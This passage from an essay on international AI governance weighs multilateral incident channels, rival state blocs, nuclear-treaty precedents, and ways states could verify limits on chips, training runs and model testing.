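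A useful channel for several states would let a victim send the same technical evidence to all of them at once. It would also require each member to make its developers search their records by a deadline, for example within two days, so that a member's failure to answer would give the victim some evidence. But the members would learn about one another's weaknesses, and a state might report a false incident to find out what foreign companies were doing.

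Other governments are already joining rival groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a Hong Kong opinion article, counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members, including Russia and Brazil. The division is incomplete, since Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China days after signing a Pax Silica declaration. Such states could carry messages between the two groups, but neither was set up to handle a crisis.

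A two-party deal could protect outsiders without binding them, as the ABM Treaty protected China. If American and Chinese companies all had to test their models for dangerous behaviour, users everywhere would benefit. But if the deal limited AI progress, a trailing state could catch up while both leaders paused. The leaders might then cut off its supply of chips to protect their lead, or decide not to pause.

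The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere shows that a state may disregard rules that others wrote. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to the ban in August 1963. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere 14 months later, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974. Washington and Moscow had more success with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they largely drafted together and then negotiated with other countries. The treaty promised help with civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. India considered the bargain unfair and never joined.

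Middle AI powers would probably ask for something similar, such as guaranteed access to the leading powers' AI systems. Access could be worth more to them than civilian reactors were to most members of the 1968 treaty, because AI has more uses. It would also be harder to grant safely, since a powerful civilian model might help its user build the systems an AI treaty would restrict.

### What several AI powers could verify

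Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Methods for working out what happens inside AI models do not yet give results that all experts would accept as proof. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without imposing limits.

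Inspectors could check promises about hardware much better than most others, because advanced chips come from few companies and large data centres are hard to hide.

| Promise | How other states could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| To own no more than a set number of advanced chips | Sales records, site visits, electricity use | Smuggled or stored chips |
| To train no model above a set size | Connections between chips, records of their use | Better methods that need less computing |
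| To test models before release | Joint tests | Models that a company uses but never releases |
| To keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Public statements and doctrine | Changes to secret command systems |

Members would have to keep lowering the limits on chips as methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result each year. After three years, a state with 100,000 chips could do what would take 800,000 today. To prevent this, members would have to halve the limits every year, and companies would have to stop using chips they had already paid for.

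Chips are also harder to assign to a country than warheads. A Chinese company can rent American-designed chips in a Malaysian data centre, so each of the three states could claim that the chips count toward another's total. The American restrictions of November 2026 covered this kind of remote access. Two states could also train one system together while each stayed below its own cap. A treaty would need to limit the size of each training project as well as each country's hardware, and inspectors would have to follow the work across borders.

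An international agency could replace separate inspections by every rival. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for civilian nuclear material, sending its own inspectors on behalf of its members. An AI agency could count chips in the same way, so fewer foreign officials would enter each data centre. But some of its inspectors might still be citizens of rival countries, and one who stole a model could cause more harm than an arms inspector who learned how many warheads a missile carried.

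No agency could inspect an idea that a few researchers had kept to themselves. If each state had a 10 per cent chance of secretly finding a method that made the chip limits useless, and the discoveries were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 19 per cent with two states to 41 per cent with five.
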